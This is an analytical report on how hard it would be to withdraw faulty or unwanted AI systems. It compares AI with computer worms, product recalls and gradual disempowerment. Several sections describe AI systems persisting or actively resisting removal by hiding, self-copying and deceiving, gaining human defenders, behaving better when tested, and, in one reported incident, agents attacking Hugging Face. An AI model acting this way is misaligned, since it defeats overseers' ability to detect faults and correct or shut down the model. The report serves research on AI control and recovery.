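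Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", their weakest grade, because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and the review does not cover the newer models in the table. Uuk and colleagues also warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. A fully realistic test of whether people could stop a self-copying AI would require releasing one.

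### Two computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. A graduate student released the Morris worm on 2 November 1988, when the internet linked about 60,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes how it reached thousands of machines overnight. The usual estimate of 6,000 comes from applying the infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a tenth of machines, to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users elsewhere estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

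University experts removed the worm from most sites in two days, though they had no emergency plan. Some sites disconnected themselves from the network, which protected them but cut them off from news of the repair. However, the worm slowed computers so badly that people noticed it at once, and most of the affected machines were in research centres with skilled staff nearby.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was much harder to remove. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but in January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Early that year, a group of companies and researchers began taking over the internet addresses that Conficker's creators used to send it instructions. This mostly cut the creators off, but the worm stayed on the infected computers. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used records from those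 addresses to track the clean-up for almost six years.

| Worm | Time | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | First night | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| Morris | After two days | None at most sites |
| Conficker | Peak, around the end of 2010 | Perhaps 5 to 6 million |
| Conficker | After six years | Nearly 1 million |
| Conficker | 2029, at the same rate of decline | About 1,000 |

The figures for 2010 and 2029 are projections from the count after six years, using the median rate of decline across 62 countries, 37% a year. Owners removed Conficker from their computers even more slowly than people replaced machines running the ageing Windows XP. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners remove programs like it, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres had sped up Conficker's removal. They suspect that some internet providers did not bother to contact customers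 about a worm that no longer seemed dangerous.

Conficker also allows a nearly controlled comparison, which is missing for AI systems. Much the same program spread in every country, so differences in its ability cannot explain why some places got rid of it faster. The number of infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. At its peak, the worm had infected about 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries and more than 1% in others. Much of this variation was correlated with the use of unlicensed software and each country's level of computer development. A system's surroundings can therefore make a large difference to how quickly people correct it, even when its ability is the same.

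The comparison between the two worms is less clean because Conficker was more sophisticated. It turned off Windows updates and antivirus software and blocked security websites. Its creators had written these defences in advance, and when the defenders changed tactics, the creators had to devise new ones because the program could not. In March 2009, they used two small mistakes by the defenders to reach some of the infected machines and install a version that was harder to cut off. A program without intelligence can therefore resist removal in fixed ways, but in this case it needed people to adapt it.

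Conficker also supports part of the reply from capability. It did its main harm in April 2009, when its creators used it to advertise fake antivirus software that close to a million people bought. After that, most infected machines sat idle for years. Nobody could fully remove the worm, but it was not very dangerous once nobody could use it. An AI system in service, by contrast, does not need new instructions to do harm. The dental firm's program would keep deleting X-rays every day on any computer where it was still running.

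### Passive persistence, human helpers and active resistance

An unwanted AI system can stay in use through passive persistence, through active resistance, or because people work to keep it running after those responsible have decided to stop it. These people might campaign for the system, hide copies or pay to host it. The three ways require very different amounts of ability from the system, with the third falling between the other two.

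| | What keeps the system running | Ability the system needs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive persistence | Nobody removes it, or nobody can reach every copy | Enough to be useful or go unnoticed | The existing fault continues |
| Human helpers | People protect it from those who want it stopped | Enough for someone to value it | The fault continues for longer, and helpers may find new uses for the system |
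| Active resistance | The system hides, copies itself or defeats repairs | Planning, deception, technical skill and resources | The harm may grow as people respond, and may become irreversible |

A system can persist passively with almost no ability, as the Conficker worm showed. The argument that only a highly capable AI could avoid removal fails here because it assumes that somebody is trying hard to remove the system. Often nobody is, because the fault is hard to see, the owners have other priorities, or the copies are on strangers' computers. A weak system could still do a great deal of damage without exploiting anything, for example by giving slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people.

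A system needs some ability to win human helpers, but it may not need much, since some people already become attached to chatbots that are not superintelligent. In a survey of 2,028 people for the UK AI Security Institute, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. During an outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts on its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many users described anxiety, lost sleep and other symptoms of withdrawal.

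The Institute also found that larger models were more persuasive on political questions, but that training specifically for persuasion made more difference. Small open-weight models with that training could rival much larger ones. The experiments measured changes in political opinion, and a model that can change someone's political views cannot necessarily persuade them to protect it. Still, the results suggest that a developer could give a fairly weak model the skill to attract defenders, even by accident.

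Helpers can also supply the abilities that models lack. A person with a bank account can pass the identity check that every model failed in the Institute's tests. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at one or two dollars an hour, so an enthusiast could keep a copy running all year for about $9,000 to $18,000. The model also fits on a powerful home computer. GPT-4o's defenders could only delay its retirement, but a few devoted users could keep an open-weight model running indefinitely.

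The argument that an AI must be highly capable is much stronger for active resistance. To hide from a determined developer, a system has to recognise attempts to stop it, predict the next one and act first, all with few mistakes. Uuk and colleagues chose to study systems that resist correction because these are harder to recover from than systems that merely behave unpredictably. They found some evidence of strategic deception in current models, but much of it came from artificial settings, and it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern. The July agents could get round countermeasures, but they were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being shut down.

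A simple model also shows the difference. The number of copies grows when new copies appear faster than people remove old ones, whether customers, helpers or the system itself make the new copies. The rates below are invented.

| Invented case | New copies each week | Copies removed each week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, people determined to remove it | 5% | 30% | 1% of the copies are left after 16 weeks |
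| Weak system, hardly anyone looking | 5% | 1% | The number doubles in about 18 weeks |
| Able system, people determined to remove it | 40% | 30% | The number doubles in about 7 weeks |

People who argue from capability usually have the first and last rows in mind, where the effort to remove the system is the same, so ability decides the outcome. In the middle row, the weak system spreads because people make too little effort to remove it. They can still reverse this by trying harder, unless the copies are out of their reach, whereas an able system might respond to greater effort by copying itself faster or hiding better.

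### Weak systems that become stronger

Even if weak systems that persist do only limited harm, ignoring them may be unsafe because they may not stay weak. Conficker's creators replaced part of their network with a more robust version within months. People who run an open-weight model can likewise replace it with a newer one that runs on the same machine. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, but its successor, which is the same size and ran on the same kind of chip, did so in 13% of runs.

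An agent may become more capable without anyone modifying it. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents, built with frameworks such as OpenClaw, that consist of a few text files and send requests to a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files, without stealing weights or finding a machine with specialised chips. If the service that runs the model switches to a better one, every copy improves at once.

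The post predicts that such agents would probably do harm comparable to that of computer viruses, not pose an existential threat, and would be similarly hard to shut down. It also warns that they could evolve. If copies differ slightly, the ones best at spreading and surviving will become more common, even if no individual copy plans to survive. Passive persistence could therefore turn into something like active resistance without much planning by any one agent. This is still a prediction, and unlike worms, these agents depend on a model whose provider can refuse their requests, though that would not stop agents that can switch to an open-weight model running elsewhere.

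A more capable system may also join a neglected one. In late 2014, about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also showed signs of Conficker. When Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses day by day, the overlap was 6%, far more than chance would produce given how few computers had either program. Conficker may not have let GameoverZeus in, since a computer without updates is vulnerable to both. But OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did benefit from what earlier agents had left behind.

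Defenders of the reply from capability can accept all of this. If the danger comes only after an upgrade, or when a more capable system arrives, capability still determines how bad things get. But the argument affects when people should act, because a weak system is easiest to remove before it improves, and a capability threshold that developers apply only at release would not prompt anyone to remove it then.

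Conficker also suggests a way to keep a weak system from becoming a strong one when nobody can remove it. After the spring of 2009, the worm's creators never regained control of the network, because defenders kept registering or blocking the addresses that infected machines contacted, which changed every day. The defenders had to do this for years, and a faster clean-up would have spared them much of that work. The method worked because every copy of the worm looked for instructions in places the defenders could predict. It would not work on a downloaded AI model, because anyone who has a copy can improve it without contacting anybody.

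## Recalls and phase-outs of airbags, aircraft, telecoms equipment and CFCs

Unlike the Conficker worm, the airbags, airliners, network equipment and refrigerants that regulators have had to withdraw could not block their own removal. The withdrawals still took anywhere from a weekend to decades. These products have no intelligence, so something else must explain the difference in speed.

### Takata airbag inflators

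An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of propellant, which burns in an instant to fill the bag. The Japanese company Takata used ammonium nitrate, which breaks down over years of heat and humidity and can then burn too fast, bursting the canister and throwing metal fragments into the car. By January 2021, these inflators had killed 18 people in the United States.

Takata knew of problems long before its customers did. When it pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, it admitted sending carmakers false test reports since about 2000. Honda began the first recall in 2008, with only about 4,000 cars, and Takata did not accept until May 2015 that its airbag inflators were defective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, then took over managing the recalls. For the carmakers and the regulator, this was a detection failure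 that Takata had helped to cause.

The recalls grew so quickly that the completion rate fell while the number of repairs was rising.

| Date | Inflators covered | Replaced or accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 5.3 million | 22.5% |
| December 2016 | About 69 million, including recalls still to come | 12.5 million | 18% |
| End of 2018 | 50 million | 33.3 million | 67% |
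| January 2021 | 67 million | About 50 million | 75% |

The 2016 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016), the 2018 figures from a monitor's report covered by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and the 2021 figures from NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The last row makes the carmakers' repair record look slightly better than it is, because "accounted for" includes inflators that nobody repaired, such as those in scrapped cars.

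The first obstacle was that different cars need different inflators, and factories could not make enough of them. Between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018, carmakers replaced about 10 million a year. At that pace, replacing all 67 million would take more than six years, even if every owner came in as soon as the part arrived. Some carmakers had meanwhile fitted new inflators of a similar Takata design, and those cars needed a second recall, as *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs* explains.

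Reaching the owners was the second obstacle. A 2015 order set carmakers a target of nearly 20 million repairs by the end of 2017, and they missed it by more than 7 million (IndustryWeek 2018). Carmakers know the identification number of every car they have built, but they may not know who owns a 15-year-old car after its third sale. NHTSA sent a bus through nine cities in the areas of highest risk to find owners and show them how to look up their cars.

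Extra effort greatly increased repair rates. In January 2018, carmakers had repaired only 6% of the 2006 Ford Rangers whose owners had been told not to drive them. Ten months later they had repaired 82%, and the rate among the riskiest Hondas had reached 96%, according to NHTSA (2018). Some of the rise for the Rangers would have come anyway, because they were a small group and their warning was new. But after two and a half years, the average repair rate for recalls in the wider campaign was only about 30%.

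### Two airliners with software faults

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with a new system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, based on readings from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157. The dates and death tolls are from Rappler (2020).

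Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) understood much of the problem soon after the first crash. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the system misfired, Boeing began to rewrite the software, and the aircraft kept flying. An FAA analysis from that period, later published by a congressional committee, estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came 132 days after the first. This was an intervention failure because the people in charge knew of the fault but chose a remedy that was too slow.

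After the second crash, regulators grounded all of the nearly 400 aircraft in service within days. China acted first, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Grounding the aircraft was easy because airliners need their regulator's permission to fly, but repairing them was much harder. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, but each airline had to complete the required work and training before flying the aircraft again, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Levin (2020) called the 20-month grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history. The FAA's decision covered only American carriers and US-registered aircraft, so other countries had to make their own decisions.

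The Airbus A320 shows how much faster a software repair can be. According to a paper for the ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down on 30 October 2025 with its autopilot engaged. It recovered, but several people on board were hurt. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. A software update to one of the onboard computers had introduced the weakness, according to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator. Engineers discussing the case in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* cited a press report that the update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight.

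On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus alerted its customers and EASA issued an emergency directive. It took effect at 23:59 UTC the next day, FLYER (2025) reported, and affected aircraft could not fly again until their computers were safe. Some 6,000 aircraft needed modification, and airlines worked on them over the weekend, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Technicians went aboard most of them to reload the previous version of the software, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

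The A320 and the MAX both had faulty software, and regulators could ground both fleets. Unlike the MAX, the A320 had an earlier software version that regulators had already approved and pilots already knew. MCAS had been part of the MAX from its first commercial flight, so Boeing had no earlier version to restore. OpenAI, like Airbus, had one, and in April 2025 it restored the previous version of GPT-4o to reduce the model's flattery. But restoring an old version only removes faults that the update introduced, and the restored GPT-4o was still sycophantic.

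### Huawei equipment in American and British networks

The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold network equipment to telecoms operators around the world. The problem is a risk rather than a malfunction. Officials fear that China's government could use the equipment to spy on a network or disrupt it, but Huawei denies that it is a threat. In 2012, a US congressional committee advised American companies to avoid both suppliers. Congress did not pass a law on removing the equipment from existing networks until March 2020.

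Congress promised in that law to reimburse smaller operators, those with up to ten million customers, for replacing the equipment. Their approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the scheme, could cover only about 39.5% of each operator's costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). In December 2024, more than four years after the law, Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. The FCC has since repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies.

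After full funding arrived in spring 2025, most operators had one year, until 8 May 2026, to remove the equipment. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), operators had certified removing the equipment under 53 of 126 applications (42%). Most of the others received extensions. By the end of May, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the total cost.

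Money was therefore only part of the problem. In the latest round of updates, about 35% of operators reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% cited a lack of workers, another 15% cited the weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. The work was still under way in late August, when the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026) set 28 September as the date for the next updates.

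Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment for a different reason. In January 2020, ministers decided to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and cap its share of the rest at 35%. But in May, American sanctions cut Huawei off from chip technology it relied on, and British security experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. On 14 July, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

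The minister responsible told MPs the decisions made that year would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years (House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020)). Operators had warned against going faster. The chief executive of BT, one of the largest, said the company would ideally want seven years and could probably manage in five, and that a forced break with Huawei could cause outages (TRT World's *UK bans China's Huawei from 5G network*). In October 2022 the government made the ban legally binding with notices to 35 operators, but also gave them 11 more months to remove Huawei from their core networks (Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*).

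Nobody outside government can tell how much Huawei equipment Britain has removed. The regulator, Ofcom, collects progress reports for the minister, but when asked for a list of breaches, it said it held none (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reported that the work had taken longer than expected, but relied largely on one analyst's commentary.

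### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used from the 1930s in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants and seemed harmless because they hardly react with anything. But this stability lets them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

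The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere, more than 40 years after the first CFCs went into use. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, but the industry disputed the science and use elsewhere kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required developed countries only to halve their use by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

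Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence grew. Developed countries had to end CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, partly because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and partly because rich countries paid for poor ones to convert their factories. World CFC production was about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The UN Environment Programme says that countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

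Governments never tried to recall CFCs. The gas already in the air will stay there for decades, and more leaks out of old refrigerators and insulation. The 2022 scientific assessment for the Montreal Protocol projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

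### What made the withdrawals fast or slow

The table shows the delay in each case from the first warning to a binding order. These dates are debatable, especially for Huawei, where officials never had a single incident to cite.

| Case | Number affected | Warning to order | Who gave the order | Substitute | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata inflators, US | 67 million inflators | About 15 years | NHTSA | New inflators, scarce at first | About 75% after 12 years |
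| Boeing 737 MAX | Nearly 400 aircraft | 4½ months | Each country's regulator | Other aircraft | Grounded in days, cleared after 20 months |
| Airbus A320 | About 6,000 aircraft | 29 days | EASA, followed by other regulators | Previous software | Nearly all within days |
| Huawei and ZTE, US | 126 applications by smaller operators | More than 7 years | Congress and the FCC | Rivals' equipment | 42% after 6 years |
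| Huawei, UK 5G | 35 operators | More than 2 years | Ministers | Rivals' equipment | Due by end of 2027, no public figures |
| CFCs | About 1 million tonnes a year | 13 years | Governments, by treaty | Other chemicals | Production ended in 1996 and 2010 |

Regulators moved fastest where they had a complete register of units and could forbid people to use them. Every airliner is registered and has a certificate of airworthiness, and airlines may not fly one that doesn't comply with a safety directive. Cars are registered too, but Americans may generally keep driving a car with an open recall. A register helps a regulator find a faulty product, but it doesn't ensure that the product gets repaired. The CFC treaty didn't need a register of refrigerators because a small number of companies made nearly all the gas, and governments could inspect their factories.

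A single authority saves less time than one might expect. No world regulator oversees aircraft, yet national regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, because its similarity to the first had convinced them all that the plane was unsafe. They took longer to agree that it was safe again. In the Takata airbag recall, NHTSA had to coordinate 19 manufacturers that were competing for the same scarce parts, and its order helped mainly by sending the first parts to the most dangerous cars. The Montreal Protocol had no central authority and relied on rules that made it expensive for countries to stay out.

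None of these products was fixed over a network. The A320 came closest because its fix was mostly software. Software can be copied without limit, so the fix avoided the kind of shortage that delayed the airbag recalls, where factories had to make each replacement inflator. Someone still had to board each of the 6,000 aircraft, but airliners regularly return to places with technicians.

Having a substitute ready matters more than any of this, because without one people either keep the faulty product or give up what it did for them. Even while banning Huawei, British ministers feared that a ban in the fixed broadband network would leave operators reliant on a single supplier. Substitutes can also have faults. Some of the new Takata inflators had to be replaced too, the A320's flaw came from an update, and the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which the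 parties agreed to cut in 2016.

Who pays affects how hard people try. American telecoms operators had little reason to hurry while the federal government covered less than 40% of the cost. Progress was still slow after full funding, so money seems to have been necessary but not enough. British operators had to pay themselves, which may be one reason they asked for a longer deadline. Takata was heading for bankruptcy, and NHTSA's head insisted that the carmakers bore "ultimate responsibility" for the repairs, according to Automotive Fleet. If no solvent company had been responsible for the airbags, the owners would have had to pay for the repairs, and many would not have done so.

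The six cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. Comparisons within a single case are better evidence, because the product stays the same while one factor changes. The Ford Rangers are the best example, because the inflators were at least as dangerous in January 2018 as in October.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general problem behind cases like these. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs fit this description well. In the 1930s, a few companies could have dropped them with little loss, but nobody knew of a reason to do so.

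Britain's treatment of Huawei offers a rough test, because the same government judged the same supplier in an old network and a new one on the same day. It ordered Huawei's complete removal from 5G, which operators had only begun to build. In fixed broadband, where Huawei had been present since at least 2005, it advised operators to stop buying new Huawei equipment within two years. The government justified this gentler treatment partly by the "established presence" of full-fibre broadband and the public's reliance on it. 5G also raised its own security concerns, but the difference is in the direction Collingridge would expect.

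Even so, old and widely used technologies are not always hard to change. The A320 family had been flying since 1988 and airlines everywhere depended on it, yet they reversed the faulty update in days. Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives open, because nobody can reliably foresee harm. By this standard, the A320's previous software was worth keeping available even before anyone knew it would be needed.

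AI developers face the Collingridge dilemma on a shorter timescale. They can test a model before release, when correcting it is still easy, but tests miss some harms. Waiting for those harms to appear is riskier with a model that spreads in weeks than with a refrigerant that spread over decades. Capability thresholds are meant to solve this problem by predicting harm early. Following Collingridge's advice would instead mean making later correction easy, which doesn't require a correct prediction.

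### Incident response for AI models

*Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, describes what this would involve for an AI developer. They want developers to prepare their response before anything goes wrong, as cybersecurity teams do because they assume that someone will eventually break in.

Most of the work falls in preparation, the first of their four stages. A developer would decide which events should trigger a response, who may order it, and what customers will use instead. Preparing smaller remedies can also save a developer from having to cut everyone off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

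O'Brien and colleagues mainly recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams dedicated to corrections, and write the possibility of a correction into their terms with customers. The last step is easy to overlook. Airlines plan for the possibility that a regulator will ground their aircraft, but a hospital that builds its records system on an AI model may assume the model will always be available. O'Brien and colleagues also want companies, standards bodies and regulators to agree on a common approach, as aviation has. These recommendations are for hosted models, since they consider most of the restrictions unenforceable once anyone can download a model.

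The recalls also suggest that a developer should keep the previous version in working order, because Airbus needed its previous version and Boeing had none to return to. The developer should also agree beforehand who pays for a substitute, since that question delayed the American operators for years. Neither is simple for AI, because older versions cost money to maintain and a customer who has built on the new version's abilities may not be able to return to the old one.

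### How far the comparison with AI holds

The recalls are too pessimistic a guide to correcting a hosted model. A developer can change a model's instructions for every user in minutes, without parts, mechanics or the owners' cooperation. It has the equivalent of a complete register, a single authority and a remote update. But users may have no substitute for the model, and in that respect the Pentagon's removal of Claude was more like the removal of Huawei equipment than the A320 repair.

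These recalls make withdrawing a downloaded model look easier than it would be. Nobody keeps a register of who has the weights, and nobody has to certify a copy before it runs. Weights also do not wear out, whereas a faulty airbag is eventually scrapped with its car.

CFCs are a closer match, because nobody can collect the gas once it is in the atmosphere, just as nobody can collect a model once strangers have copied it to their computers. The treaty worked because governments regulated the few companies that made CFCs. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so governments could likewise act before release. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market is a step in that direction, though it does not cover copies people already have.

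But AI lacks two features that made the CFC treaty succeed. First, damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas, so eliminating 99% of production solved most of the problem, whereas a single surviving copy of a dangerous model can be enough to cause harm. Second, scientists could detect illegal CFC production by measuring the air, even from the other side of the world. No instrument detects copies of a model running on private computers, so a government that broke an agreement might never be caught.

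The recalls also leave out the central possibility in the argument from ability, that a system could oppose its own withdrawal, because no airbag or aircraft could do so. The opposition came from people, as when Takata falsified its tests, the CFC industry disputed the science, and Huawei fought the British ban for months. Product recalls therefore can't show how long people would need to withdraw a system that was working against them, which would take longer than the times in the table.

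The Takata airbag case gives some idea of how a misaligned AI system could make faults harder to detect. False test reports helped to hide the fault in Takata's inflators for about 15 years. Once carmakers became suspicious, independent engineers could take inflators from old cars, test them in a laboratory and establish why they burst, because an inflator does not behave better when it is being tested. An AI system that can recognise a test might behave better during it. Its developer, like the carmakers, would then be relying on evidence from a source with a reason to mislead, but could not settle the matter in a laboratory.

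## Dependence on AI across an economy

When one AI model is withdrawn, its customers usually switch to another, just as carmakers replaced Takata's recalled airbag inflators and refrigerator makers switched to other coolants when governments phased out CFCs. Withdrawing all AI would mean doing the work without it, which no country has tried across its economy.

### Retiring one model

Developers retire models routinely. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company will have retired eight Claude models in the eleven months to the end of November 2026. The table shows some of the retirements due between late 2026 and early 2027 for customers who build on the models directly. The Google dates are the earliest possible ones and come from the June edition of Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

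| Model | Access ends | Notice | Recommended successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 October 2026 or later | Exact date announced separately | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 October 2026 or later | Exact date announced separately | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | GPT-6.1 Sol |
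| GPT-4o (last versions) and GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-Realtime, for voice | 20 January 2027 | 6 months | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
| Whisper, for transcription | 26 February 2027 | 6 months | GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | GPT-6 Sol |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, without explaining why. Customers who build on a preview model may get as little as two weeks.

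These retirements are fairly easy because the successor is already running. A customer can send the same requests to both models, compare the answers and switch when satisfied. Google Cloud's *Model versions* advises customers who missed the deadline to switch their application to the recommended model and then test whatever is critical.

A retirement can also be reversed. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them to the public again one day. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it retires models because keeping old ones available is costly and complex, and acknowledges drawbacks, including that researchers can no longer study them.

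Every successor in the table is another AI model from the same company, so if a model had to be withdrawn because of a fault, its successor might share that fault. In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down a family of related models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Pentagon had to replace everything from Anthropic, its only supplier on classified networks, and needed about 220 days. The more models people have to give up, the less we can infer from routine retirements about how long replacing them will take.

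### Stopping without a successor

If someone found the same fault in every AI records system that the 1,000 dental practices could buy, each practice would need a clerk to do the filing. If 600 people still knew the job and colleges trained 200 more a year, the practices would be fully staffed in two years. If only 200 people still knew it, full staffing would take four years, or 16 if the colleges had closed most of their courses and trained only 50 people a year.

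The practices could switch the software off on the first day in all three cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet find stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. The paper therefore focuses on whether people can still take the work back in practice, rather than whether they have a right to.

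### From "What failure looks like" to gradual disempowerment

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a society could reach this point slowly. He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly. It is easier, for example, to train a system to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out whom to support. Similarly, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints. At first this might improve policing, but eventually the easiest methods would be to hide failures and discourage people from complaining.

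For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, however, choosing the measures would become a job for AI, with its own measurable target. Christiano doesn't expect a single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. This failure to detect the problem becomes a failure to intervene, since any country that did slow down would soon fall behind its rivals.

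The scenario in the second half of *What failure looks like* requires more capable AI. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would score well because good scores help them gain it. They would behave well for as long as that helped them gain influence. Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, which a war or natural disaster might trigger. Christiano thinks people could withstand such a failure only after a large, deliberate and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on the machines.

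Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop the slow half of this account without requiring that AI systems seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people. People exert some control deliberately, as voters and consumers. They also have influence without trying to use it, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.

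Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, the income from that work would go to whoever owned the AI, and households would have less say over what firms produce. People might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while a shrinking share of the economy served them. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until ordinary households could not afford necessities.

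Communities that adopted ruinous beliefs tended to fail, and their beliefs disappeared with them, which limited how harmful culture could become. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such beliefs in circulation without human believers. They give the small example of "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data for other models, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A developer can correct its own chatbot but cannot remove the character from everything people have written about it.

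Governments currently depend on citizens for taxes and on police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need taxes less and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lived on AI profits and had largely automated security forces. They also warn that a remedy in one area can do damage in another. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would ease the economic problem but make people dependent on the state just as they lost their leverage over it.

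Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole institutions. In their scenario, people could no longer correct the overall arrangement, even if no single AI system were misaligned and each did exactly what its owner asked.

### How the way back could close

People are likely to lose skills early. Kulveit and colleagues call one cause anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it, even if AI cannot yet do it well. An economy could therefore lose a skill because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue this from incentives and do not measure any skills lost this way. The Pentagon's experience is mild evidence against rapid loss, since some of its staff went back to doing Claude's tasks in Excel within weeks. But the department had used Claude only since 2024, and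 those staff had learned their jobs without it.

Organizations close fallbacks for a similar reason. A manual dispatch room, a paper archive or a second supplier costs money every month and earns nothing until something breaks. A manager who closes one saves money immediately, and if the AI later fails, a successor may have to cover the losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over, all of which look wasteful when nothing is failing.

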